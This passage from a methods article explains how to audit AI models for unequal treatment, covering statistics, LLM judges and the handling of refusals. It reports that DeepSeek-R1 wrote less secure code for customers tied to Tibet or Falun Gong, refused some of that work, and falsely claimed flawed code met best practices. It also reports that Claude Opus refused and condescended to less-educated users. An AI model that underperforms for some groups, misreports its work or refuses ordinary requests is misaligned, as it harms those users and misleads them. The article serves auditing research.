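Here δ is the difference the cue makes to the probability of a "yes". Suppose a model recommends a treatment to 30 percent of men and 40 percent of women with the same condition. Two runs for men would disagree 42 percent of the time and two runs for women 48 percent, an average of 45 percent. A run for a man and a run for a woman would disagree 46 percent of the time, so the 10-point gap adds only one point to the flip rate.

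A flip rate can fall below the noise floor even when the model treats the two groups differently. If the model recommends the treatment to 70 percent of men and 80 percent of women, two runs for men disagree 42 percent of the time, but a run for a man and a run for a woman disagree only 38 percent of the time. An auditor who measured the floor only for men might conclude that sex made no difference. McNemar's test avoids this error because it compares the number of changes in each direction.

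A paired audit needs enough discordant pairs, meaning pairs in which the two outputs differ. In a small pilot with four cases, 5 of 24 decisions changed when the description of the patient stayed the same, and 6 of 24 changed when the patient was instead described as a Black woman on Medicaid. Without the first figure, the second might have looked like evidence of bias. A change in the wording of one prompt spoiled some of these comparisons, but the pilot was too small to settle anything anyway, since even a 4–0 split among four discordant pairs has a p-value of 0.125.

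Auditors can reduce the noise by setting the temperature to zero. This removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. A model run by an outside company still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39 percent of the main model's noise.

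But both methods change what the auditor is testing. At temperature zero, a cue that raises the probability of a "yes" from 49 to 51 percent reverses the answer every time, while a cue that raises it from 60 to 90 percent leaves it the same. If users get answers at the default temperature, the audit should use that setting too.

Rerunning the same prompt misses variation from wording. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tested whether models call software functions correctly, found that rewording the prompt changed the results more than rerunning it did. An auditor therefore needs placebo cues as well as reruns.

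### An audit with 1,386 comparisons

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) measured the noise floor, corrected for multiple comparisons and tested for equivalence in a single audit. They gave models descriptions of patients in pain and changed only the patient's race and sex, which they stated or suggested with a name. In the first study, four models read six cases, rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. The second study tested 24 configurations of 17 models, with some models run at more than one setting. It added 50 cases written by a clinician, for which the models decided whether to offer an opioid and whether the dose should be high or low.

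In the first study, Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9 percent of pairs of identical prompts that stated the patient's race and sex. The rate was about the same, 19.3 percent, when one prompt in the pair described a White man and the other described a patient of a different race or sex.

Young and Matthews also used seeds, which are numbers that fix a model's random choices if the software supports them. When both prompts had the same seed, Gemma's flip rate for a change of patient fell to 5.7 percent. Sharing a seed can therefore make a matched-pair comparison more precise, but an auditor shouldn't compare this rate with a noise floor measured on different seeds. In the second study, half of the configurations that accepted seeds showed no benefit from sharing them, including every one with reasoning turned on.

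The second study compared each of the seven other identities with White men, for every configuration, outcome, set of cases and type of cue. That made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 had a p-value below 0.05. Young and Matthews corrected for the number of comparisons in two ways.

The Holm correction limits the risk of even one false alarm within a family of related comparisons. Here each family covered the seven identities for one configuration, outcome, set of cases and cue. The smallest of the seven p-values has to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the next below 0.05/6, and so on until one fails. Six differences passed, and in all of them the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than a White man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often.

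The Benjamini-Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. The researcher ranks all 1,386 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/1,386. All results up to the last p-value that meets its limit count as findings. No p-value met its limit. The strongest result, in which the model Beam rated Black women's pain 0.17 points higher, had a p-value of roughly 0.0007, which was low enough to pass the correction within its family of seven tests but not across the whole study.

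The stricter result is the better guide to whether these models treat patients differently in general. With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in each of the 198 families, about ten could have one by chance. The six differences were all in the same direction, which is harder to attribute to chance, but four of them came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and relied on some of the same answers about White men. Anyone planning to use that model in a hospital would have good reason to test it again with new cases.

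### Showing that a gap is small

A test that finds no significant gap may have had too little power to detect one. An equivalence test can show that a gap is small. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be acceptable, and calculates a 90 percent confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, the researcher can call the two groups equivalent within that margin.

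Young and Matthews chose a margin of one point for pain ratings, and all 574 differences in their second study fell within it. They took one point as half of a change that matters to patients with chronic pain, but this is generous because a smaller gap between groups could still matter. However, on the 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were also within a quarter of a point. They added the equivalence tests to the first study after writing a draft, which would be a concern if the conclusion depended on the margin, but the conclusion about pain ratings in the second study hardly depends on it.

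The results for opioids are less certain. In the first study, some 95 percent intervals extended as far as 25 percentage points below zero or 20 above it. The study could not have reliably detected a model that recommended strong opioids to 50 percent of White men and 30 percent of Black women. The second study gave clearer results. Of 238 differences in how often models offered an opioid, 229 were within 10 points of zero and 170 were within 5. However, nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered opioids to White men at least 95 percent of the time, so they could have offered them to another group at most 5 points more often.

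The first study also shows how clustering can make a test look more powerful than it is. Its minimum detectable effects for opioids were between 4 and 14 points, which seems precise enough to rule out a 20-point gap. Young and Matthews calculated them as 2.80 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the within-pair differences and n is the number of pairs. Each comparison had 30 or 60 pairs, but all of them came from the same six cases. When Young and Matthews treated the case as the unit of analysis, the intervals became much wider. With six cases, even a gap in the same direction in all six has a p-value of 0.031, so no result could have passed the Holm correction.

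Using two names for each group also prevented a possible mistake. Given only names, Gemma 3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. Nearly all of this gap came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points above his but only 0.010 above Todd Walsh's. If the researchers had used only Greg Baker, the model would have seemed to rate White men's pain lower than everyone else's. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so the name may not be the cause.

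### Judging one employer from a few applications

Researchers who study employers can't collect hundreds of answers from each one. In *Reasonable Doubt*, Kline and Walters (2021) asked how much they could learn about a single employer from four to ten applications.

Suppose an employer gets two applications with White names and two with Black names, and calls back only the two with White names. An employer who picked two of the four at random would do this one time in six, so the result is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Kline and Walters therefore combined it with data on how other employers in the same experiment behaved, which they call indirect evidence. If such one-sided results are much more common than chance would explain, most of the employers who produce them are probably discriminating.

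A reanalysis of an experiment by Nunley and colleagues with 2,305 job openings estimated that at least 85 percent of the employers who called both White applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. A simpler model in the same reanalysis, which assumed that all employers who discriminate do so to the same degree, gave an estimate of 62 percent. Both figures are grounds for suspicion, but an investigator who required 80 percent certainty would accuse these employers only under the first model's assumptions.

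Kline and Walters estimated that 17 percent of employers in that experiment discriminated against Black applicants. They calculated that a regulator who sent ten applications per job could identify 7 to 10 percent of these employers while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 employers, that would mean finding about 12 to 17 of the 170 who discriminate and wrongly accusing one or two. A regulator who instead sent four applications and accused every employer with a p-value below 0.01 would make more accusations, but most of them would be wrong.

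The method assumes that the employers all come from one population, so that the behaviour of some is evidence about the others. An employer in an unusually fair industry could be suspected partly because of what employers elsewhere did. The method also assumes that an employer's response to one application doesn't depend on the others. Kline and Walters found no clear sign of such dependence in experiments with four or eight applications per job, but Phillips found it when he combined seven experiments. Kline and Walters expect the assumption to fail if a researcher sends hundreds of applications to one job.

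### Combining related cues

An auditor of a model can use the same idea when there are many cues and few outputs for each. In CrowdStrike's grid, "based in Tibet" appears with each of the 12 contexts. Pooling the contexts would give 3,000 programs for Tibet and 3,000 with no place. If the programs were independent, the minimum detectable effect would fall from 10.7 points to about 2.9. Pooling would also replace 12 comparisons with one, so the correction for multiple comparisons would be milder.

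*Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley and colleagues, 2025) gives sample-size calculations for crossed designs in which each factor has two options. These designs are efficient because every output helps estimate the effect of every factor.

The combined figure is an average, so it is most useful when the cue has a similar effect in every context. If mentioning Tibet made code for control systems worse and code for banks better, the two effects could cancel out. Combining Tibet with the Uyghurs and Falun Gong requires the stronger assumption that the model responds to all three for the same reason. An auditor should decide which cues belong together before seeing the results, because it is easy afterwards to group the phrases that happened to produce bad code. Adding contexts also doesn't add tasks, so all 3,000 programs would still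 come from CrowdStrike's 50 tasks.

### When the auditor can ask without limit

An auditor of a single model seldom needs indirect evidence, because direct evidence is cheap to collect. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for 37,440 short answers from 12 configurations. Programs cost more, but a small research group can still afford 1,000 per prompt. If the first results are too imprecise, the auditor can collect more data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did for their hiring rankings.

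However many times each task is run, the number of tasks and names limits an audit's precision. Suppose the true quality gap varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model fails about 20 percent of the time on any given task. An auditor can afford 1,000 requests for each of two cues. If these cover 10 tasks with 100 runs each, the standard error of the average gap is about 6.6 points. If they cover 500 tasks with two runs each, it is 2.0 points. A million runs of the same 10 tasks would still leave a standard error of 6.3 points, because the extra runs would add almost no information about other tasks. Once there are enough runs to estimate the noise, new tasks are usually a better use of money than more repeats.

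With enough data, even gaps too small to matter become statistically significant. At 100,000 independent programs per prompt, the minimum detectable effect in the CrowdStrike example would be about half a percentage point. With samples that large, the auditor should report the size of the gap and whether it exceeds a margin chosen beforehand.

An auditor who can send unlimited requests may also be tempted to continue until a significant difference appears. If the auditor checks the results after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, the risk of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 14 percent. The auditor can avoid this by fixing the number of requests in advance or by using a stricter threshold at each check.

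The auditor must also make sure that all the answers come from the same version of the model, run in the same way. In Young and Matthews's second study, a compressed copy of Gemma 3 on a local computer recommended a high opioid dose about 25 percentage points less often than a more precise copy run by an outside company. The two also differed in their software and prompt format, so the compression may not be the cause. A company can also change a model without changing its name. If an auditor sent all the school's requests on Monday and all the casino's on Friday, the effect of an update in between could be mistaken for a difference between customers. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend recording when each request was sent and mixing the conditions in random order, so that an update would affect both customers about equally.

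## Measuring the quality of an answer, including answers that were refused

An audit with enough requests to measure a gap precisely may still miss the harm if it measures the wrong outcome. Many audits of employers and landlords record only whether a reply came, which would reveal little about AI models because they reply to almost everything. To detect unequal quality of help, an auditor needs a way to score the answers and a rule for requests that get no answer. Researchers who study landlords, officials and financial advisers have faced both problems.

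### Replies that help less

One landlord in Hanson and Hawley's Craigslist experiment answered both inquiries about the same home. The landlord demanded references and a Social Security number from Tremayne Williams, writing "work ref. rental ref. name address and ss#", but told Brett Murphy that the home was available and offered a viewing. A researcher who only counted replies would record this as equal treatment.

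In *Subtle Discrimination in the Rental Housing Market*, Hanson, Hawley and Taylor (2011) went back to the text of the replies for the 3,153 pairs with one White and one Black name. They measured how fast landlords answered and how much they wrote. They also searched for wording such as greetings, polite closings, offers to show the home and requests for background checks.

White names did slightly better on most of these measures. Landlords took an average of 7 hours and 9 minutes to reply to White names and 7 hours and 48 minutes to reply to Black names, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The share of landlords who greeted only the White sender was 2.4 percentage points higher than the share who greeted only the Black sender. The gaps for polite closings, contact details and descriptions of the home were between 1 and 2 percentage points. Landlords were no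 more likely to mention fees or background checks to Black names. The researchers suggest that landlords may avoid openly discouraging anyone for fear of legal trouble, and encourage White renters instead.

Some of these gaps probably come from replies that landlords never sent, since a landlord who doesn't reply doesn't write a greeting either. Landlords replied to White names more often than to Black names, by 4.5 percentage points. The effect is clearest in the word counts, which averaged 25.9 for White names and 23.7 for Black names when a missing reply counted as zero words. Landlords answered 53.9 percent of inquiries overall. If that rate also holds for these pairs, then given the 4.5-point difference, the replies landlords sent averaged about 46 words for both groups.

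Comparing only landlords who answered both inquiries avoids this problem. Among them, the share who wrote more to the White name was about 4 percentage points higher than the share who wrote more to the Black name. For faster replies, the difference was about 5 points. So the replies seem to have differed, but Hanson and colleagues probably go too far in describing the gaps in wording as additional to the gap in reply rates.

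German welfare offices provide a clearer case of equal reply rates and unequal help. Hemker and Rink (2017), in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, wrote to all of them with requests that randomly varied five traits. Reply rates showed no detectable differences, but senders who appeared not to be German got significantly worse answers, which might deter them from applying for benefits. The researchers could measure this because they had designed the requests to let them score the content of the replies. Discrimination also seemed stronger in offices run by local governments than in those belonging to the national bureaucracy, although the two kinds of office may differ in other ways.

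### Advice the client can't judge

A person who gets bad advice may not know it. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) had trained auditors present different investment portfolios to financial advisers. Some portfolios chased recent high returns, a mistake that suits advisers' financial interests. Others held very cheap index funds, which do not serve those interests.

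The advisers failed to correct their clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that benefited advisers. They recommended actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. Such a client could leave the meeting satisfied, so a customer survey might not have revealed the problem.

This audit compares each client's advice with what that client needed, rather than with another client's advice, because clients with different portfolios need different advice. When a cue is a good reason to change the answer, an auditor of AI can likewise score each answer against a standard written for that user. Much like the advisers' clients, people who ask a model for code they can't read are poorly placed to judge what they get, so their ratings would be a poor measure of whether the code is safe.

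### The same programs on four measures

Code seems easier to score than advice, but different measures can still disagree. Gupta and colleagues collected about 36,000 programs from two models, with and without a description of the developer, and scored them in four ways:

| Measure | Gemini 2.5 Pro: plain prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 18 descriptions | GPT-OSS-120B: plain prompt | GPT-OSS-120B: 18 descriptions |
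|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test (average) | 67.6% | 66.0% | 36.7% | 41.2% |
| Maintainability index (range of averages) | 75.6 | 65.8 to 73.5 | 75.6 | 75.8 to 76.9 |
| Style score out of 10 (range of averages) | 4.1 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.6 | 6.5 to 6.7 |
| Security warnings | 40 in all | | 916 in all | |

Describing the developer in the prompt lowered Gemini's share of correct programs by an average of 1.54 percentage points and raised GPT-OSS's by 4.52. Gemini's programs also scored lower on a maintainability index and slightly better on a measure of style. The differences in maintainability were negligible for GPT-OSS but not for Gemini. When the prompt described the user as a junior Spanish woman, a randomly chosen Gemini program would score lower on the index than one from the plain prompt about three times out of four.

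The researchers suggest that text in the user's own language lowered the index, and some of the results fit this. Gemini's index fell least for Indian developers, and its answers to them also contained the fewest greetings and other traces of the description. But GPT-OSS wrote in the user's language in about a quarter of its answers, and its index did not fall. The effect may depend on whether a model puts such text inside the program or around it.

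The security measure produced only 40 warnings, all minor, for about 20,000 programs written by Gemini. Contest problems mostly require a calculation, so the programs have little need to handle passwords or databases. Equal security scores on these tasks are weak evidence that Gemini would write equally secure websites for every user.

The study may also overstate the effect on ordinary users. Gupta and colleagues tried five ways of presenting the description and chose the one that left the most traces in the answers. That was a reasonable way to look for an effect, but a short note in a coding tool's settings might change the code less.

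### Wrong answers and withheld answers

Multiple-choice questions avoid most disputes about scoring. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, which were current in 2024, by putting a short biography of the user before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science exam questions. On the misconception questions, all three models got fewer answers right for users with less education and for non-native speakers of English. The largest drop was for users in both groups.

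Claude Opus also refused to answer less educated, non-native users almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.61 percent when the prompt had no biography. The other two models refused such users no more often than anyone else. The researchers read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44 percent of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1 percent of those to highly educated users. Claude avoided questions about subjects such as nuclear power and anatomy with less educated users from Iran or Russia, though it answered the same questions correctly for others.

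The researchers calculated accuracy as correct answers divided by all questions, so a refusal lowered the score as much as a mistake did. This prevents a model from improving its accuracy by refusing difficult users. But the two failures affect people differently, since someone who is refused can look elsewhere, while someone who gets a wrong answer may believe it. The separate refusal rates let readers distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

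A language model wrote most of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the gaps. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues found a gap between the most and least fluent prompts, which shows that a disadvantage for people who write weak English has outlasted the 2024 models, but not that models still react to a stated biography.

### Long answers and good answers

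Researchers can count words easily, and a longer reply often reflects more effort. But a landlord who lists fees, references and background checks may write more than one who simply offers a viewing. One of Claude Opus's refusals was about 50 words long, including a remark about the user's "life experiences in your small village", although naming one of the listed options would have answered the question.

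The same problem affects code. Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, gave several models 34 coding requests that real users had written. Longer requests got longer code with more comments, but not better code. If senior developers write longer requests than juniors, a score based on length would be higher for seniors even if both groups got equally good code.

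A judge model may also give longer answers higher scores even when they are no better. An auditor can test for this by adding a few needless sentences to some of the answers and having the judge score both versions. If the padded versions score higher, the auditor needs to change the judge's instructions or use a different judge.

A checklist is usually safer than a general score. In the earlier example of a renter trying to recover a deposit, the auditor could list the facts that a good answer must contain, such as the landlord's legal deadline and where to file a claim. The judge would mark each fact as present, missing or wrong. As with any standard of quality, the auditor should write the list before seeing the answers.

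### How a judge's mistakes change a gap

Even a good judge makes some mistakes. Suppose a judge decides whether programs are vulnerable. Its sensitivity is the share of vulnerable programs that it correctly identifies, and its specificity is the share of secure programs that it correctly passes. If the true share of vulnerable programs is p, the judge will report:

measured rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

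The first part counts the vulnerable programs that the judge catches, and the second counts the secure ones that it wrongly flags. If the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for two customers, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives:

measured gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would therefore measure a gap of 10 percentage points as 8. It wouldn't find a gap where none existed, except by chance. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity add up to 100 percent would find no gap, however large the true one was.

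Unequal mistakes are more dangerous. In this invented example, the judge always catches 90 percent of the school's vulnerable programs and wrongly flags 10 percent of its secure ones:

| True rate, school | True rate, casino | Casino's vulnerable programs caught | Casino's secure programs wrongly flagged | Measured rate, school | Measured rate, casino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 90% | 10% | 26% | 34% |
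| 20% | 20% | 90% | 20% | 26% | 34% |
| 20% | 30% | 75% | 5% | 26% | 26% |

The first two rows have the same measured gap, but in the second the code is equally secure and the judge is stricter with the casino. In the third row, a more lenient judge hides a real gap. We can't tell these cases apart from the measured rates alone, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong gap.

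### CrowdStrike's judge

CrowdStrike checked its judge by having a person score 85 randomly chosen outputs with the same instructions. The judge was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code and had an F1 score of 0.89. An F1 score combines the share of vulnerable programs that a judge catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

An accuracy of 91 percent on 85 outputs means the judge made 77 correct decisions and 8 mistakes. With 8 mistakes, an F1 score of 0.89 means it correctly identified between 31 and 34 vulnerable programs. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one is therefore between 0.79 and 0.85, regardless of how the mistakes divide between missed flaws and false alarms.

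If the judge was equally accurate with every prompt, its mistakes would have shrunk CrowdStrike's gaps by 15 to 21 percent. The measured gap of 8.2 points for an industrial control system in Tibet would then correspond to a true gap of about 10 points.

But 85 outputs are too few to check the assumption. CrowdStrike tested 121 versions of the system prompt, so the sample averaged less than one output per version. Suppose the judge had a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 92 percent with the plain prompt. A measured rate of 19 percent would then mean that about 13.4 percent of programs were truly vulnerable. If the judge wrongly flagged 17.5 percent of secure programs instead of 8 percent when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the measured rate would rise to 27.2 percent for equally secure code, which would account for the whole published gap.

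No evidence shows that the judge did this, but it's a fairly small change in strictness. To detect it with 80 percent power, a person would have to score about 190 secure programs for each of the two prompts. An auditor can reduce this work by scoring only the few comparisons that matter most. If the errors turn out to be unequal, the auditor can correct each rate separately by solving the first formula for p.

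### Hiding the cue from the judge

The most likely reason for unequal mistakes is that the judge can see the cue. CrowdStrike did not report whether its judge saw the system prompt.

Blinding means hiding the cue from whoever scores the output. Removing the prompt may not be enough, because the output may also reveal the cue. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, about 65 percent of Gemini's responses contained a greeting such as "Hola" or "Namaste", and about a third contained several words in the user's language. A judge could often have guessed the user's nationality from the answer alone.

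An auditor can therefore blind the judge in several steps:

1. Extract the program and discard the text around it.
2. Replace names of customers, places and groups with the same neutral words in every program.
3. Mix the programs in random order and have the judge score each one in a separate session.
4. Ask the judge, after it has scored them all, to guess which cue each program came from. If it guesses better than chance, some clue remains.

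Discarding everything except the program can also remove useful content, such as an explanation in Spanish that helps a Spanish-speaking beginner. The auditor should score such an explanation separately and tell the judge who it is for.

Some outputs can't be blinded. A website called "Uyghurs Unchained" is about Uyghurs on every page, and replacing all of its text might break it. Here, attacking the finished program with ready-made exploits, as Hirundo did, is better than asking a judge. A test that tries to open the administrator's page without a password gets the same result whatever the site is about.

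The auditor can also run a matched-pair audit of the judge to measure directly how mentioning Tibet affects its scores. The auditor takes programs written with the plain prompt and has the judge score each one twice, once labelled as code for Tibet and once as code for an unnamed customer. Because the program is the same both times, any consistent difference in the scores comes from the judge.

In a study by Janzen and colleagues, men and women solved programming tasks with the help of an AI model, and other models reviewed the 97 solutions. Men's and women's programs passed the tests about equally often, but the reviewers approved more of the women's. One group of reviewer models approved 52.6 percent of women's programs and 36.2 percent of men's, while Anthropic's models approved 84.6 percent of women's and 81.9 percent of men's.

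A reviewer that knows the author's gender may be reacting to it, and one that sees only the code may prefer a certain style. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 1,067 reviews covered only 97 solutions, about 11 reviews each. Still, an auditor who relied only on such a reviewer might have concluded that the models write better code for women.

### When the auditor guesses who is asking

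Mistakes about which group a user belongs to can also distort the measured gap between groups. In a matched-pair audit, the researcher knows the cue because they assigned it, but a company studying its real chat logs usually has to guess users' race from their names.

Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured how such guesses change a known racial gap in party registration. They had three language models and several traditional tools guess the race of about 20,000 voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records the race that people report. In this sample, 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of White voters were registered Democrats. When they grouped voters by guessed race instead, the gap shrank by 36 to 65 percent, depending on the tool, because each guessed group contained many people from other groups.

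A study of chat logs that relies on names could find almost no difference in quality even if a substantial one exists. But relying on names won't necessarily shrink every difference equally. In a study of voters, some tools made the difference in average age between White and Black voters look larger than it was.

### Why answered requests aren't comparable

When the model refuses a request, the judge has no answer to score. Leaving out refused requests and comparing only the answers can bias the comparison, even if the auditor assigned the cue at random and the judge makes no mistakes.

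Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, explains why with a study of American election officials. White, Nathan and Faller wrote to the officials under Latino and non-Latino White names, asking what the sender needed to vote. Officials answered 70.5 percent of the messages sent under White names and 64.8 percent of those sent under Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were.

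Each official belongs to one of four types:

| Type | Answers a White name | Answers a Latino name |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers | Yes | Yes |
| Answers only White names | Yes | No |
| Answers only Latino names | No | Yes |
| Never answers | No | No |

The replies to White names come from the first two types, while the replies to Latino names come from the first and third. Randomization made the two groups of officials alike when the e-mails went out, but those who replied may differ. Suppose the officials who answer only White names also write rather curt replies. They lower the average friendliness towards White names and are missing from the Latino average, so they make the officials as a whole look less biased.

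This is called post-treatment selection because the selection happens after the cue (the "treatment") and is partly caused by it. For officials who answer only one kind of name, the effect of the name on friendliness doesn't exist, since one of the two replies would never be written. Coppock found the mistake in 7 of 20 audits of legislators and 9 of 29 audits of employers.

He reanalysed the election study in several ways. When he compared only the replies, those to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When he counted a missing reply as "not friendly", the gap rose to 6.1 points, which was statistically significant. The second figure measures something slightly different, since it includes officials who didn't answer as well as those who sent an unfriendly reply.

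Another approach is to look only at people who always answer, whichever name they receive. The officials in the study were in matched pairs, and the gap was 5.6 points among the 719 pairs in which both members replied. But this estimate assumes that both officials would also have replied to the other name, which the experiment couldn't check. The landlords in the Craigslist study each received both names, so those who answered both come closer to being people who always answer.

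In one example from the voter study by Pipal and colleagues, the voters' true race was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3 percent of the voters it labelled, the highest figure for any tool, but it labelled only half of all the voters and often left out the hard cases. A traditional tool was right 94.1 percent of the time when it kept only the half it was most confident about.

Haiku's missing labels also distorted the results for age. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels made the difference look 6.0 years larger. Haiku left some voters unlabelled, particularly older Black voters, and this accounted for 4.4 of those 6.0 years. A judge model that refuses to grade some answers could distort an audit in the same way.

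### How refusals can reverse a gap

According to CrowdStrike, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. The model's written reasoning often included a detailed plan, sometimes with pieces of code, before it replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the model itself. With 250 requests for each version of the prompt, a 45 percent refusal rate would leave about 138 programs to score.

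CrowdStrike did not report how it treated these refusals when it calculated the share of vulnerable code. The choice could matter a great deal. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 requests with the plain prompt and the same 1,000 for Falun Gong. Of these, 550 are for simple programs and 450 are for harder ones, such as websites with private accounts. The model answers every plain request, but for Falun Gong it refuses all the harder ones:

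| | Plain prompt | Falun Gong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple programs: vulnerable | 55 of 550 (10%) | 77 of 550 (14%) |
| Harder programs: vulnerable | 135 of 450 (30%) | none delivered |
| All delivered programs: vulnerable | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 77 of 550 (14%) |
| Requests that got a secure program | 810 of 1,000 (81%) | 473 of 1,000 (47%) |

When compared on the same tasks, the model's code for Falun Gong is less secure by 4 percentage points, and the model refuses nearly half of the work. An auditor who compares only delivered code would conclude that the code for Falun Gong is more secure by 5 points, because refusing the harder tasks removes the programs most likely to have flaws.

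The 45 percent refusal rate and the 19 percent plain rate come from CrowdStrike, but the rest of the example is invented. If the model refused tasks at random, comparing the delivered programs would give the right gap for those tasks. If it mostly refused the simple ones, the comparison would exaggerate the gap. An auditor can check which is happening by comparing refusal rates across tasks.

Booz Allen's study has the same weakness. The models it tested refused at very different rates, so their scores may come from different mixtures of tasks.

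### Counting refusals as outcomes

The simplest remedy is to keep every request in the analysis and report three shares, which in the example are:

| Outcome | Plain prompt | Falun Gong |
|---|---|---|
| Secure program | 81.0% | 47.3% |
| Vulnerable program | 19.0% | 7.7% |
| Refusal | 0% | 45.0% |

Each share is based on the same 1,000 requests, so selection can't distort it. The shares also show why a single score can mislead. If refusals count as failures, the plain prompt does better by 33.7 points. If only vulnerable programs count as failures, the Falun Gong prompt does better by 11.3 points, because a refused request can't produce a vulnerable program.

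Which count matters more depends on the harm. A user who is refused knows it and can try another model or hire a programmer, but a flaw may stay hidden until someone exploits it, so for some users a vulnerable website is worse than none. An auditor who wants a single score should decide beforehand how bad each outcome is and publish the three shares as well.

These shares don't show whether the model writes worse code for Falun Gong when it does help. To find out, the auditor can limit the comparison to tasks that the model completes with both prompts. In the example, these are the 550 simple programs, and the comparison correctly gives rates of 10 and 14 percent.

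Identifying tasks that would be answered with either prompt is easier when auditing a model than an official, because the auditor can repeat each task many times with each prompt. If the model completes a task every time with both prompts, the auditor can reasonably treat it as one the model always answers. A quality comparison limited to these tasks applies only to them. If the model sometimes refuses a task, the attempts it completes may not be typical of its attempts at that task, for example because it had planned a simpler program in those cases.

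### Calculating the best and worst cases

An auditor who can't tell which requests the model would always answer can still calculate bounds, the smallest and largest effects that fit the data. In the example, suppose the auditor has only the totals for delivered programs, and that the model would also answer with the plain prompt any request it answers for Falun Gong.

The model would then always answer 550 of the 1,000 requests, and 14 percent of these got vulnerable code when the customer was Falun Gong. With the plain prompt, the model produced 190 vulnerable programs. Anywhere from none to all of those could be among the 550, so the vulnerability rate for these requests with the plain prompt is between 0 and 34.5 percent. Mentioning Falun Gong could therefore have made the code up to 14 percentage points worse or up to 20.5 points better. The true effect in the example, 4 points worse,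 is within these bounds.

These bounds are too wide to show whether the code got worse, but they do show how much any firmer conclusion depends on assumptions about the refused requests. Coppock's bounds for the election officials were even wider, from 66 points less friendly to 65 points more friendly. Bounds are narrower when refusals are rare, or when the auditor calculates them separately for each kind of task.

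### Answers that never finished

A model can also fail to answer for technical reasons. GPT-OSS-120B left many programs incomplete because it reached the limit on answer length. Gupta and colleagues retried many of these requests with a higher limit but eventually stopped because of the cost. Of the 1,055 programs for the plain prompt, 275 were still unfinished, compared with an average of 203 for the prompts that described a developer.

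This could explain the surprising improvement in GPT-OSS's results. The published rates apparently count an unfinished program as a failure. If so, the plain prompt produced 72 more unfinished programs than the other prompts and about 48 fewer correct ones. Among finished programs, 49.6 percent passed with the plain prompt and about 51.0 percent with a description, so the gain shrinks from 4.5 points to about 1.4.

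However, comparing only finished programs repeats the mistake of comparing only answered requests. If a description helped the model finish more hard problems, those problems would lower the model's pass rate among finished programs and hide part of the benefit. Depending on how many of the unfinished programs would have been correct, describing the developer could have made the results up to about 22 points worse or 24 points better. The extremes are unlikely because three-quarters of the unfinished programs were for hard problems, many of which the model would probably have failed anyway. Rerunning the unfinished requests with a higher limit, kept the same for every prompt, would narrow the range.

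## What an outcome-based audit cannot show

Suppose an auditor matches the requests, runs enough tasks, blinds the judge, counts the refusals, and finds that a model writes vulnerable code more often for customers in Tibet. This result is an average over the tested requests. It does not show whether the word "Tibet" caused the flaw in any particular program, why the model behaves this way, whether some untested phrase has a worse effect, or what customers will get next year.

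### From an average gap to one flawed program

In one of CrowdStrike's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to write a payment program for a financial institution in Tibet. It wrote secret values directly into the code, handled users' data unsafely and made errors that would have stopped the program from running, yet it said the program followed "PayPal's best practices". When the prompt didn't mention Tibet, it wrote a secure program.

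The Tibetan institution can't conclude from this that the mention of Tibet caused the flaws. Even if mentioning Tibet had no effect and every program had the plain prompt's 19 percent chance of being vulnerable, the plain prompt would produce a secure program and the Tibet prompt a vulnerable one in about 38 of 250 pairs. CrowdStrike says its finding is about the long-term average and that the phrases don't make every program insecure.

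The published rates still set a minimum for the share of flawed programs that the added phrase caused. With the phrase "for an industrial control system in Tibet", 272 of every 1,000 programs were vulnerable, compared with 190 for the plain prompt. If the phrase sometimes causes a flaw but never prevents one, 190 of the 272 would have been vulnerable anyway. The phrase would then have caused the other 82, or 30 percent, and any one flawed program would more likely be the result of ordinary error. If the phrase also prevents some flaws, it must have caused more than 82. The rates alone are consistent with the phrase having caused anywhere from 30 to 100 percent of the 272.

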